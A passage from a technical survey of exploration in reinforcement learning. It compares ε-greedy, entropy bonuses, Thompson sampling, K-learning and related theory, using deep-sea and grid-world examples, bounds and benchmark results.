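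*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) has the most striking deep-sea results so far. Its method uses only one network. Before each episode, the agent trains the network on a mixture of real experience and 50 invented transitions, which have random states and actions and a random reward between 0 and 1. It then freezes the network and acts greedily until the episode ends. The invented transitions count for less as the agent sees more real outcomes it did not predict.

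On a 20 × 20 grid whose chest always held treasure, this agent learned the route in all ten runs, after 602 episodes on average. Bootstrapped DQN with 20 heads, each with a fixed random network added to keep the heads' guesses distinct, took 5,210. Ordinary DQN failed in all ten runs of 10,000 episodes, as expected, since even a uniformly random agent would have only about a 1% chance of opening the chest in that many episodes.

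On a 50 × 50 grid, the new method, using a larger network, needed an average of 1,925 episodes over six runs. Vashishtha lists more than 10^15 episodes for DQN on this grid, but that figure comes from the 2^50 calculation, not from a run.

The method depends heavily on optimism. The invented rewards average 0.5, far more than the penalty for a step, so unexplored moves look worth trying. When Vashishtha drew the invented rewards from a distribution with an average of zero, the agent never found the treasure on the 20 × 20 grid. It succeeded again, in about 612 episodes, when each invented reward was the highest of ten such draws. Following one random value function for a whole episode therefore works only if some of those functions are optimistic enough to make a long trip look worthwhile despite the penalties.

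### Problems built to defeat dithering

Deep sea is hard for a dithering agent because only one route leads to the reward, a single mistake is final for that episode, and the penalties discourage the agent from taking that route. Such tests are deliberately artificial. Osband and colleagues call the chains in their 2016 paper "toy problems", and the later paper describes the rewards in the pole task as specifically designed to require deep exploration. It is fair to ask how much these tests prove about tasks that were not designed for this purpose.

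Deep sea becomes easy if each right move on the diagonal gives a reward of 0.01/N instead of a penalty of the same size. Trying right once in a diagonal cell is then enough to make it the greedy action there, so the agent learns the diagonal cell by cell. With N = 20 and ε = 0.1, it needs fewer than 70 episodes on average to open the chest, although the grid and the horizon are unchanged. A long horizon therefore makes ε-greedy exponentially slow only if there is also a long stretch in which rewards are absent or misleading.

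The 2016 paper suggests that many Atari games are more like the easy version because their small rewards always indicate part of an optimal policy. This may be why dithering performs well in them. The paper adds that dithering would be hopeless if those games gave a small reward for dying.

The number of episodes needed also grows with the length of the unrewarded stretch. With two choices at each step, a random agent needs about 1,000 episodes to get through ten unrewarded steps and about a billion to get through 30. A fast simulator might supply a billion episodes, but a robot or a medical trial could not. Osband and colleagues similarly argue that efficient exploration matters most in real systems, where data are expensive.

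The worst case rules out a guarantee that ε-greedy will learn every problem in polynomial time, so anyone who relies on it needs some reason to think their problem is not like deep sea. The proof does not show how common problems like deep sea are.

As with bandits, a guarantee about growth can be loose at a given problem size. In theory, UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that uses a table, should learn deep sea in on the order of N^7 episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 1.3 billion episodes for N = 20, far more than the million that a random agent needs. The guarantee is lower than the random agent's learning time only on larger grids, such as N = 50, where it is about 800 billion episodes and the random agent needs 1.1 quadrillion.

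Most guarantees of efficient learning require strategic exploration, yet agents with simple heuristics succeed in many domains. To address this mismatch, Liu and Brunskill's *Identifying Sufficient Conditions for Random Exploration to Yield PAC RL Algorithms* (2018) derives bounds for Q-learning with purely random exploration that depend on the structure of the problem. Dann and colleagues later derived problem-dependent bounds for ε-greedy, with a matching lower bound.

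## When is epsilon-greedy provably good enough?

An ε-greedy agent mostly follows its greedy policy and occasionally takes a random action. This works badly in deep sea, where the only better policy differs from the greedy one in every row. But if a better policy differs in just one or two actions, the agent will soon try it by chance. It only has to find a policy that beats its current one, rather than the best one, and then repeat the process. Dann and colleagues built their theory of ε-greedy on this idea.

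### The myopic exploration gap

Their agent is an idealised variant of DQN. Before each episode, it fits its value estimates to all its data by least squares, working backwards from the last step to the first. It then plays one ε-greedy episode and adds the results to its data. ε stays constant, and the rewards in an episode are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The agent's function class, such as a table or a neural network, must contain the true optimal values and be able to represent every possible regression target. A real DQN instead takes small gradient steps on samples of its experience, so the guarantees do not strictly apply to it.

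The myopic exploration gap, α, measures how easily such an agent can discover that a greedy policy π is not the best. When the states fit in a table, it is

$$\alpha(\pi) = \max_{\pi',\; c \ge 1} \frac{V(\pi') - V(\pi)}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where π′ and c have to satisfy, for every step h, state s and action a,

$$\mu_h^{\pi'}(s,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\varepsilon}(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_h^{\pi}(s,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\varepsilon}(s,a).$$

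V(π) is the total reward that π earns on average. μ^π is the probability that an agent following π takes action a in state s at step h, and the superscript ε marks the same probability for the ε-greedy version of π. The number c, which the paper calls the exploration radius, therefore limits how much less often the ε-greedy agent takes a given action in a given state than an agent that follows π′ or π exactly.

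The square root comes from sampling error. Detecting a difference of Δ in average reward takes about 1/Δ² useful episodes. If only one episode in c is useful, the total is about c/Δ², or 1/α².

The robot in the first example has learned to fetch the small coin on its right. If we divide the coins' values by 10, they are worth 0.1 and 1, and the better policy, which goes down three times, earns 0.9 more. If the robot's greedy action is wrong in all three cells on the way, then with ε = 0.1 it makes the three moves with probability 0.025³, or once in 64,000 episodes. So c is 64,000 and 1/α² is about 79,000. If the robot already prefers to go down in the two lower cells, it needs only one random move, and 1/α² is about 58.

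Dann and colleagues proved that the number of episodes in which the agent follows a policy it ought to reject is, ignoring logarithms, at most of order

$$\frac{H^2 d}{\alpha^2}.$$

Here α is the smallest gap among the policies to be rejected, for example all those more than 0.1 worse than the best. The Bellman–Eluder dimension d measures the complexity of the learning problem, roughly as the number of times new data can reveal an error in the value estimates that earlier data did not. If the value estimates are stored in a table, d is at most about the number of states times the number of actions.

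Like the earlier guarantees, this one can be loose. With d = 64 for a 4 × 4 grid, the bound is about 45 million episodes, though the robot should find the large coin by chance after about 64,000.

However, some dependence on α is unavoidable. For tables with S states, the paper constructs problems in which ε-greedy needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes. In the simplest one, the agent can leave a path at any step and collect a small, certain reward. If it stays to the end, it gets a reward of 1 with probability 3/8, which is better on average. But if its first sample of that reward is 0, leaving becomes the greedy action at every step, and the agent gets a second sample only if random exploration makes it stay at every step. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of H², among other things.

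In the worst case, every action has to be random, so c can be as large as (A/ε)^H. (The paper's main text has this limit upside down, as (ε/A)^H, which is impossible because c is at least 1. The proof in the appendix has it the right way up.)

What does this mean for regret? Suppose that h well-chosen random actions are always enough to reveal a better policy, so that α is at least of order (ε/A)^(h/2) times the reward the current policy is missing. Over T episodes, random actions cost about εT, and following bad policies costs about √(T/ε^h), leaving out everything except T and ε. The two are equal when ε is T^(−1/(h+2)), which gives a regret of

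$$T^{(h+1)/(h+2)}.$$

For h = 1 this is T^(2/3), the rate for ε-greedy on bandits when the gap between the arms is unknown. For h = 13 it is T^(14/15), which is still sublinear, but the average loss per episode falls only as T^(−1/15). Even ignoring constants, it takes 10^15 episodes to fall to a tenth, compared with 1,000 for h = 1.

### Three grid worlds

Whether epsilon-greedy can readily find a better policy depends on the rewards as well as the layout. Dann and colleagues show this with three versions of one grid, in which the agent has 13 steps to get from the start to the goal, which leaves no time for a detour. The best route is the same in all three.

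In the first version, only the goal gives a reward. A greedy policy that is wrong at every step has no better policy nearby, and its gap is

$$\alpha = \frac12\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2}.$$

With A = 4, ε = 0.1 and H = 13, 1/α² is about 3 × 10^21. This figure applies to the worst greedy policy the agent could have. If only one sequence of moves reaches the goal, an agent that breaks ties at random until it sees a reward would need about 4^13 (67 million) episodes to reach it, which is still a lot for such a small grid.

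In the second version, there is a breadcrumb every B steps along the best route, worth 1/(2H) the first time the agent reaches it. Any policy that isn't optimal misses a breadcrumb or the goal, and it can pick up at least one more by changing at most B actions. The gap is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{2H}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{B/2}.$$

With a small reward every three steps, 1/α² is at most about 4 × 10^7, which is about 60 trillion times smaller than without these rewards. The formula leaves out the chance that a random action spoils one of the other ten steps, which would roughly double the figure. Because the rewards are small, each improvement is harder to detect, but this multiplies 1/α² by only H², while shortening the random stretch from 13 steps to 3 divides it by 40^10.

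The third version also has breadcrumbs, but they lead to the bottom left corner, away from the goal. The agent learns to follow this trail just as quickly. Once it collects every breadcrumb, no small change to its policy earns more. To earn more, it would have to give up the trail and walk all the way to the goal, so 1/α² is again 3 × 10^21. A designer who adds intermediate rewards therefore has to make sure that the rewards lead to the goal, and frequent rewards alone are no evidence that a task is easy.

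Potential-based shaping is a popular way to add rewards safely. The designer assigns each state a potential and changes the rewards by the difference in potential between one state and the next. These differences cancel over an episode, so every policy's total reward stays the same. In the tabular case, the myopic exploration gap depends on rewards only through these totals, so shaping does not change it. This is puzzling because shaping often speeds up learning in practice.

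Dann and colleagues trace the benefit to the agent's initial estimates. In their example, the agent makes a series of left-or-right choices, and one sequence leads to the goal. The shaped reward is 1 for the first correct choice and −1 for the first mistake after that. If all estimates start at 0, an untried choice looks better than a known mistake, so the agent corrects its route one choice at a time and needs only about H/ε episodes. If they start at −1, an untried choice looks as bad as a mistake, so the agent has to guess the whole sequence, which takes about 2^(H−2) episodes. The speed-up therefore comes from optimistic initial estimates, and optimism is a form of directed exploration, even though the agent nominally uses ε-greedy.

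### Environments that random actions can cover

Some environments are easy whatever the rewards are, because random actions soon reach every state. Liu and Brunskill studied an agent that acts uniformly at random for a fixed time and then greedily, which is epsilon-greedy with ε dropping from 1 to 0. Their result depends on the covering length, the number of steps after which the agent has tried every action in every state with probability at least 1/2. If the covering length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so does the time Q-learning needs.

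The bound on the covering length depends on how much time a random walk through the environment spends in each state in the long run, and on how narrow the walk's worst bottleneck is. Both properties are favourable when actions are "locally symmetric", meaning that every action that leads from one state to another has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Most grid worlds have this property. On an open 10 × 10 grid, the bound is about two billion steps, although a random walk would probably need only a few thousand. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the covering length grows with the size of the environment, but not for estimating the number of steps needed.

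Liu and Brunskill also suggest that symmetry explains why ε-greedy learns the Atari game Pong, since a player can always undo the last change in the ball's angle when returning it. The argument ignores the ball's speed and the edges of the field and assumes a predictable opponent, so it is more of an analogy than a proof. Their standard hard case is a chain where a direct route to the far end exists but a random walk takes exponentially long to get there. Success therefore depends on whether the agent can make a mistake without losing its progress, not just on whether a short route exists.

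Covering length gives a lower bound on the myopic exploration gap used in the newer theory. If random actions cover the environment in L episodes, the gap is at least about 1/√L times the difference in reward between the optimal policy and the current one. The gap can be much larger when small rewards lead to the goal, because an agent can follow them without visiting the rest of the environment.

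Exploration is also easy when actions hardly affect the next state. If switching from one action to another changes the probability of any next state by at most a factor of δ, then the exploration radius is at most Aδ^H/ε. When δ is no more than 1 + 1/H, δ^H is less than e, so with A = 4 and ε = 0.1 the radius stays below 109 however long the episode is. When δ = 1, actions don't affect the next state, and the problem is a series of contextual bandits. This condition doesn't help with most games, because different buttons lead with certainty to different screens, which makes δ infinite.

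An agent may not need random actions if everything it has to learn about is beyond its influence. For example, a shop deciding how much to stock may face demand that doesn't depend on its orders, so it learns about demand equally well whatever it orders. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves a regret bound for problems of this kind that grows as √K over K episodes and in proportion to the number of values that the outside factor, such as demand, can take.

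*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that ε-greedy can also be efficient when an agent trains on many tasks at once, provided the tasks are diverse enough and the agent shares policies between them. Deep sea shows why this could work. Suppose an agent trains on 20 versions of it, with treasure at depths 1 to 20 on the diagonal. Once the agent can reach depth 7, it needs only one lucky move to find the treasure at depth 8. With ε = 0.1, and even if its greedy choice in each new cell is wrong, it would reach the bottom in about 700 episodes by always exploring from the policy that reaches deepest, instead of the 10^26 it needs with a single chest. However, somebody has to supply the intermediate tasks.

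### Linear-quadratic control

In one classic control problem, random noise is as good as any method can be. The linear-quadratic regulator describes a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the control input, plus random disturbances. The cost is quadratic, so large deviations and large inputs are disproportionately expensive. With one state variable x and one input u, the system is

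$$x_{t+1} = p\,x_t + q\,u_t + w_t,$$

where w is the disturbance and the agent doesn't know p or q.

The simple approach is to estimate p and q, compute the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact, and add Gaussian noise to its output. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that the performance gap between a controller computed this way and the optimal one is proportional to the square of the estimation error. Their analysis gives a regret of order √T over T steps. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can beat this rate. With n inputs and m state variables, the best possible regret grows as √(n²mT), and the simple approach achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, on every system that a linear controller can stabilize.

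Regret grows as about √T in this problem, rather than T^(2/3) as in bandits, because a small amount of noise adds regret only in proportion to its variance. A random pull in a bandit adds the same regret however rarely the agent makes one. If the variance falls as 1/√t, the noise adds about √T regret in total. The squared estimation error then also falls as about 1/√t, so the errors add about √T as well.

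The agent does need some noise in its actions. If it always sets u = −kx, the state evolves as (p − qk)x plus the disturbance, so the agent can learn p − qk from the data but not p and q separately. With k = 1, a system with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with p = 1 and q = 0.6, although their best controllers differ. Any deviation from the rule lets the agent tell the two systems apart. Because the system is linear, what the agent learns near its usual path holds everywhere else, so it doesn't have to search for distant rewards. This makes the result hard to extend to a robot that has to discover, say, that a door opens.

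### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) checked whether these sufficient conditions for efficient learning hold in the environments people use, and did so more thoroughly than anyone before them. They built the BRIDGE dataset from 155 deterministic versions of common benchmarks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen games and 33 from MiniGrid mazes. For each, a program listed every reachable state, sometimes tens of millions, so that they could compute the best policy exactly. To make this possible, they cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and, in most Atari games, let the agent act only twice per second.

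They found that in 104 of the 155 environments, the agent could act optimally by evaluating a random policy and always choosing the action with the highest value. The robot's grid has this property. If the robot moves down and then acts at random, it finds the large coin one time in 16, so moving down is worth 0.625 in the original units. Moving right is worth 0.0625, and the other two moves are worth nothing. Choosing the action with the highest value therefore gives the optimal move, down, even though the random policy itself performs very badly.

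PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The effective horizon extends this idea to environments where the agent has to look further ahead. It is based on an algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy), which settles one action at a time. From the current state, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each one with random actions to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward and moves on to the next step. With A actions and a horizon of H, this takes H²A^k m steps in total. The effective horizon is

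$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k\,\bigl(k + \log_A m_k\bigr),$$

where m_k is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The total is then H² times A to the power H_eff, so the effective horizon replaces the full horizon in the exponent.

The number of repetitions matters as much as the depth of the search. If just one sequence of actions earns a reward, the random policy's values still rank the correct action highest, but GORP needs so many repetitions to detect this that the effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon. If every correct action adds 1 to the reward, the effective horizon is short, even if the agent gets the whole reward only at the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps of training, compared with about 10^25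 in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The same distinction applies to *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal when a language model writes an answer token by token and a checker marks it right or wrong. A token has a positive value only if some correct answer is still reachable, so always taking the highest-valued token leads to one. But a long string of random tokens is almost never a correct answer, so estimating those values by sampling random answers would be infeasible.

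Laidlaw and colleagues compared how well the effective horizon and four older bounds predict the performance of deep reinforcement learning. The correlations in the table show how well each bound ranks the environments that an algorithm solved by the number of steps the algorithm needed. The error is the factor by which the bound typically differed from that number.

| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
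|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^10 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^6 |
| Number of states (optimistic agent) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Looking ahead and ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 × 10^5 | 8 × 10^4 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The effective horizon ranks the environments best, about as well as PPO's and DQN's results predict each other (0.77). It also predicts with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm will succeed at all. For PPO, that is clearly better than the older bounds, which reach at most 75%. For DQN, which explores with ε-greedy, the older covering length bound is nearly as accurate, at 85%.

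Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that the effective horizon accurately predicts the effect of reward shaping, but their evidence is weaker. Over 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid mazes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN.

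A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness to BRIDGE by giving every action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result. GORP failed in most of the environments because it memorises a fixed sequence of actions. Its successor, SQIRL, explores in the same random way but trains a neural network to predict the values, so it can respond to states it has never seen. The proof assumes only that the network predicts well on the kind of data it trained on, a much weaker assumption than in most theories of directed exploration.

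SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It did well in 85% of the environments that both DQN and PPO solved, and in none that both failed. Its settings had to be tuned separately for each environment, so it is a tool for explaining deep reinforcement learning rather than a competing method. In six full-length Atari games, it beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two, which suggests that the findings are not due only to the short episodes.

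These results explain much of the success of random exploration, but the bounds are for GORP and SQIRL, which act randomly after a fixed opening. An ε-greedy agent is mostly greedy, so it can get stuck where they would not. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan describe a problem in which going left at every step earns H and going right at every step earns H − 1. GORP solves it immediately, with an effective horizon of 1. But Dann and colleagues' analysis doesn't rule out an ε-greedy agent settling on going right. The agent would then have to change every action to do better, so their bound is exponential.

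Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan take this as a sign that the myopic exploration gap is too pessimistic to be useful. They may be right, since an agent that could get trapped in theory might rarely get trapped in practice. But they left the gap out of their comparison, partly because it is hard to compute for an arbitrary environment, so nobody knows how well it would have predicted DQN's results. The effective horizon is also hard to compute, because it requires a complete table of the environment. For a new task, the practical test is probably to run random episodes and see whether some first actions lead to noticeably better results than others.

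## Does an entropy bonus lead an agent to what it does not know?

An entropy bonus keeps a policy random. Entropy bonuses have a better reputation for exploration than ε-greedy, which hardly anyone claims leads an agent to what it has yet to learn. Recent theory papers such as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still introduce them as a way to encourage exploration. We can see where the bonus puts the randomness by working out the best policy exactly.

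### The best policy under an entropy reward

Take a single decision first. The agent has an estimate Q(a) for each action and chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \tau\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

Raising π(a) slightly changes this sum at the rate Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ. At the maximum, the rate has to be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So Q(a) − τ log π(a) equals some constant V, and because the probabilities add up to 1,

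$$\pi(a) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)-V}{\tau}\right),\qquad V = \tau\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\tau}\right).$$

This is the Boltzmann policy again, with the entropy weight τ as its temperature. V, the highest value the sum can reach, is close to the largest Q when τ is small. If all A actions have the same Q, V exceeds that Q by τ log A.

With many steps, the same calculation applies at each one, and the V of the next state stands for everything that follows. The result is the soft Bellman equation:

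$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr],\qquad V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) turned it into soft Q-learning, an algorithm that replaces the ordinary maximum in Q-learning with this soft maximum.

These equations don't include how much data supports Q. Two actions with the same estimate get the same probability at any τ, even if one estimate rests on a thousand tries and the other on none.

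The entropy reward also changes which policy is best, so it costs something even when the agent knows everything. The best policy with the entropy reward must do at least as well as the ordinary best policy on reward and entropy combined. Entropy is between 0 and ln A at each step, so what it gives up in reward is at most the most entropy it could collect:

$$\text{loss in true return} \le \frac{\tau\ln A}{1-\gamma}.$$

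With τ = 0.01, the 18 actions of an Atari joystick and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.89. An agent that can earn 1 per step can earn a discounted total of 100, so it loses at most 3%.

The loss can matter much more when rewards are small. Suppose one button in a room gives a reward of 0.02 per step and the other 17 end the episode, while in a second room all 18 buttons do nothing. The first room is worth 2 and the second 0, but the entropy reward raises the second room's value to 2.89, so the agent goes there and presses buttons at random.

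Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the loss eventually shrinks much faster than this bound as τ falls, roughly as exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ depends on the problem. For example, if one action is better than another by 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the agent takes the worse one about once in 22,000 decisions. This is good if the agent's estimates are right, but if it has their values swapped, it will try the better action just as rarely.

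### Reinforcement learning as inference

Much of the confidence in entropy as a principled way to explore comes from a link with probability theory. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a widely used tutorial, sets out this link. Every step is assumed to have a hidden label, "optimal" or "not optimal", and the probability of "optimal" is proportional to exp(r/τ). The problem is then to infer which actions the agent probably took, given that every label in an episode was "optimal".

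If the environment is predictable, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each sequence of actions proportional to exp(total reward/τ). The robot has 64 possible sequences of three moves. If τ = 1 and the robot knows about both coins, going down three times has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000. Going right three times has a weight of 2.7, and each of the other 62 sequences has a weight of 1. So the robot goes down three times with probability 99.7%. Working backwards from the last step to find the probability of each single move gives the Boltzmann policy and the soft Bellman equation.

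In an unpredictable environment, this inference goes wrong because assuming success also makes lucky outcomes more probable. At τ = 1, a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise would be valued at 5.4, although its average reward is 0.1. Levine corrects this by inferring the agent's actions while holding the environment's probabilities fixed, which restores the average over next states in the soft Bellman equation.

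This view lets researchers apply the tools of statistical inference to control problems. Levine also lists "a natural exploration strategy based on entropy maximization" among its benefits. The vocabulary suggests that the agent weighs how likely each action is to be the best.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that an entropy bonus does not lead an agent to what it does not know. The formula treats the agent's average estimate of each reward as a fact. If the robot knows only about the small coin, it has a 1.5% probability of going down three times and the same probability of bumping into the left wall three times. A real posterior would assign these plans different probabilities, because the first might be the best plan and the second certainly isn't.

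"Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference" argues that reinforcement learning was already an inference problem, in which the unknown is the environment. An ideal agent would work out what each action might teach it and how it could use that knowledge later. The number of possible futures grows exponentially, so practical agents have to approximate. Thompson sampling is an approximation that tracks the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Deriving an entropy bonus by treating exponentiated rewards as probabilities leaves this uncertainty out.

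### One unknown action

Their main example is a bandit with N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second always gives the same reward, either 2 or −2, and the agent considers both equally likely. The rest give slightly less than 1. The agent knows all this, so it would only need to try the second action once to learn its reward. If the reward is −2, the agent loses 3 on that step compared with taking the first action. If it is 2, the agent can gain 1 on every later step by continuing to take the second action.

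Let N be 100, let the 98 remaining actions pay 0.99, and let τ be 0.2. The unknown action has an average of 0, so the Boltzmann policy picks it with probability

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{1/0.2}+98\,e^{0.99/0.2}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}985}.$$

An agent following the Boltzmann policy makes about 14,000 picks on average before it tries the unknown action, though a single try would reveal the payoff. Thompson sampling needs two picks on average, because it samples a payoff of 2 for that action half the time and picks the action whenever it does. Even ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 does better than the Boltzmann policy, since it picks the action once in 1,000 picks on average.

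Lowering τ to 0.1 makes the agent pick the unknown action far less often still, about once in two million picks. Raising τ makes the agent pick it more often, but at most one time in 100, when it chooses uniformly. In the paper's calculations, the average regret over the two cases is 1.5 for the best possible agent and 2 for Thompson sampling, regardless of the number of actions, N. For soft Q-learning, the average regret grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature.

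The example depends on the starting estimate of 0. If the agent began by assuming that the unknown action pays 2, even a greedy agent would try it at once. That exploration would come from the optimistic estimate, not from the entropy bonus.

O'Donoghue and colleagues then tested soft Q-learning on deep sea, a grid where only an unbroken run of moves to the right reaches the reward. In the tabular version, soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with grid size, while Thompson sampling worked well on large grids. The pattern was the same with small neural networks. The network comparison isn't perfectly even, because the agent based on Thompson sampling used an ensemble of 20 networks, but the tabular comparison doesn't have this problem.

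On a wider set of test tasks, soft Q-learning did markedly worse on those that need efficient exploration, and also did worse on some basic tasks with more actions. The paper attributes this to the temperature of 0.01, which was tuned for deep sea and made the agent act at random too often on other tasks, even though it explored too little on deep sea.

### Adding a term for uncertainty

K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, keeps the soft Bellman equation and the Boltzmann policy but adds one term to the reward. With the discount factor left out, its values are

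$$K(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau\,n(s,a)} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr],\qquad V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{K(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here r̄ is the estimated reward, n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and σ is a constant. The new term is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as the agent tries them more. Since the term is part of the value, it also raises the values of earlier states, so the agent will travel to reach an unfamiliar place.

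The term comes from valuing an uncertain quantity X at τ log E[exp(X/τ)], which is the mean plus the variance divided by 2τ when X is normally distributed. In Levine's analysis, using this formula made the agent overrate the gamble, which is harmful because the agent has to be lucky again every time. When the uncertainty comes from what the agent does not know, overrating is useful because the agent has to find out only once.

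In the bandit with one unknown action, the formula raises that action's score from 0 to 1.86 at τ = 0.2. At the same temperature, the agent then picks it 44% of the time instead of once in 14,000 tries. At the temperature K-learning prescribes, it picks the action more than 90% of the time. After one try nothing is left to learn, so τ drops to 0 and the agent becomes greedy. K-learning's average regret on this problem is at most 2.2, and on deep sea it performed about as well as Thompson sampling.

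*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) adapted the method to agents that learn a policy directly. The agent adjusts τ by gradient steps until σ²/(2τ²), where σ is now its current uncertainty, matches the policy's entropy on average. The entropy weight therefore falls as the agent learns. Soft actor-critic also adjusts τ automatically, but it does so to keep the policy's randomness near a fixed target, regardless of how much the agent knows.

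On deep sea, a plain actor-critic solved grids up to a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Adding a simple uncertainty bonus raised the limit to about 50, and the full method reached 100, the largest size in that test. In a longer test at depth 250, the full method found the goal within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs. It changes both the form of the bonus and the entropy term, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain from 50 to 100 is due to the entropy term.

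*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) bases its definition of "optimal" on the probability that the best policy visits a state and takes a given action there. In one example, the last of a row of states pays either 1 or −1, with equal probability. In each earlier state, the agent can move on at a tiny cost or leave for a dead end that pays nothing. Moving on is the best action with probability 1/2 in each of these states, but an agent that draws each action separately from these probabilities almost never reaches the last state, as in deep sea. The best policy reaches the second state only if the last state pays 1, and in that case it always moves on. An agent that draws actions in line with the paper's probability, which accounts for this, reaches the last state in two episodes on average.

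Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible for most problems. The paper's method, VAPOR, approximates them by choosing the visit probabilities λ that maximise

$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Bigl(\bar r(s,a)+\sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log\lambda(s,a)}\Bigr),$$

summed over the steps of an episode, where σ(s, a) measures the agent's uncertainty. The square root combines an uncertainty bonus with an entropy term, and each state and action in effect has its own temperature. Where σ is 0, both disappear, so the agent gets no reward for randomness where it has nothing left to learn. VAPOR has a regret bound that matches the best known ones for Thompson sampling and K-learning under the same assumptions, and it learned large deep-sea grids faster than either. A simplified version for neural networks, tested on 57 Atari games, matched the peak median score of an agent with a fixed entropy weight in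 about two-thirds of the frames.

*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) fixes the inference view differently, by adding a second hidden label for whether the agent is uncertain. The reward becomes a weighted average of the estimated reward and the uncertainty, so an agent that knows little about an action largely ignores its unreliable reward estimate and tries the action to learn about it. For problems small enough for a table, this gives regret close to the best possible in the long run.

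### What looking ahead achieves

Haarnoja and colleagues made the best argument for the entropy reward in 2017. Ordinary Boltzmann exploration adds randomness only to the current action, while an entropy reward also steers the agent towards states where its policy will be random later. This effect can't appear in the bandit with one unknown action, because the bandit has only one step.

Looking ahead can help an agent reach an unknown state much sooner. Suppose the row of states with the dead end has 20 states. An agent that chooses between the two buttons at random reaches the last state about once in 2^19 episodes, or roughly 524,000. Now suppose an agent with an entropy reward knows the layout, values the unknown last state at its average of 0, and has a τ large enough to make the moving costs negligible. Every sequence of button presses then has about the same expected reward, so the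 soft Bellman equation makes all sequences about equally likely. If the dead end has only one button, there are 20 sequences, and one of them leads to the last state, so the agent gets there about once in 20 episodes.

However, this advantage comes from the number of buttons in the dead end. Suppose the dead end has two or four buttons, and the agent knows that none of them does anything.

| Buttons in the dead end | Average episodes with an entropy reward | Average episodes when choosing at random |
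|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| 4 | 92 billion | 524,288 |

The agent knows equally little about the last state in all three cases. With four useless buttons, most of the possible sequences lie in the dead end, so the entropy reward draws the agent there. Tarbouriech and colleagues list soft Q-learning as taking exponential time on the version of this problem with two buttons everywhere. Deep sea also has two buttons in every cell, and every cell in a row has the same number of steps left. Both directions therefore offer the same future entropy, so counting future entropy gives the agent no reason to head for the chest.

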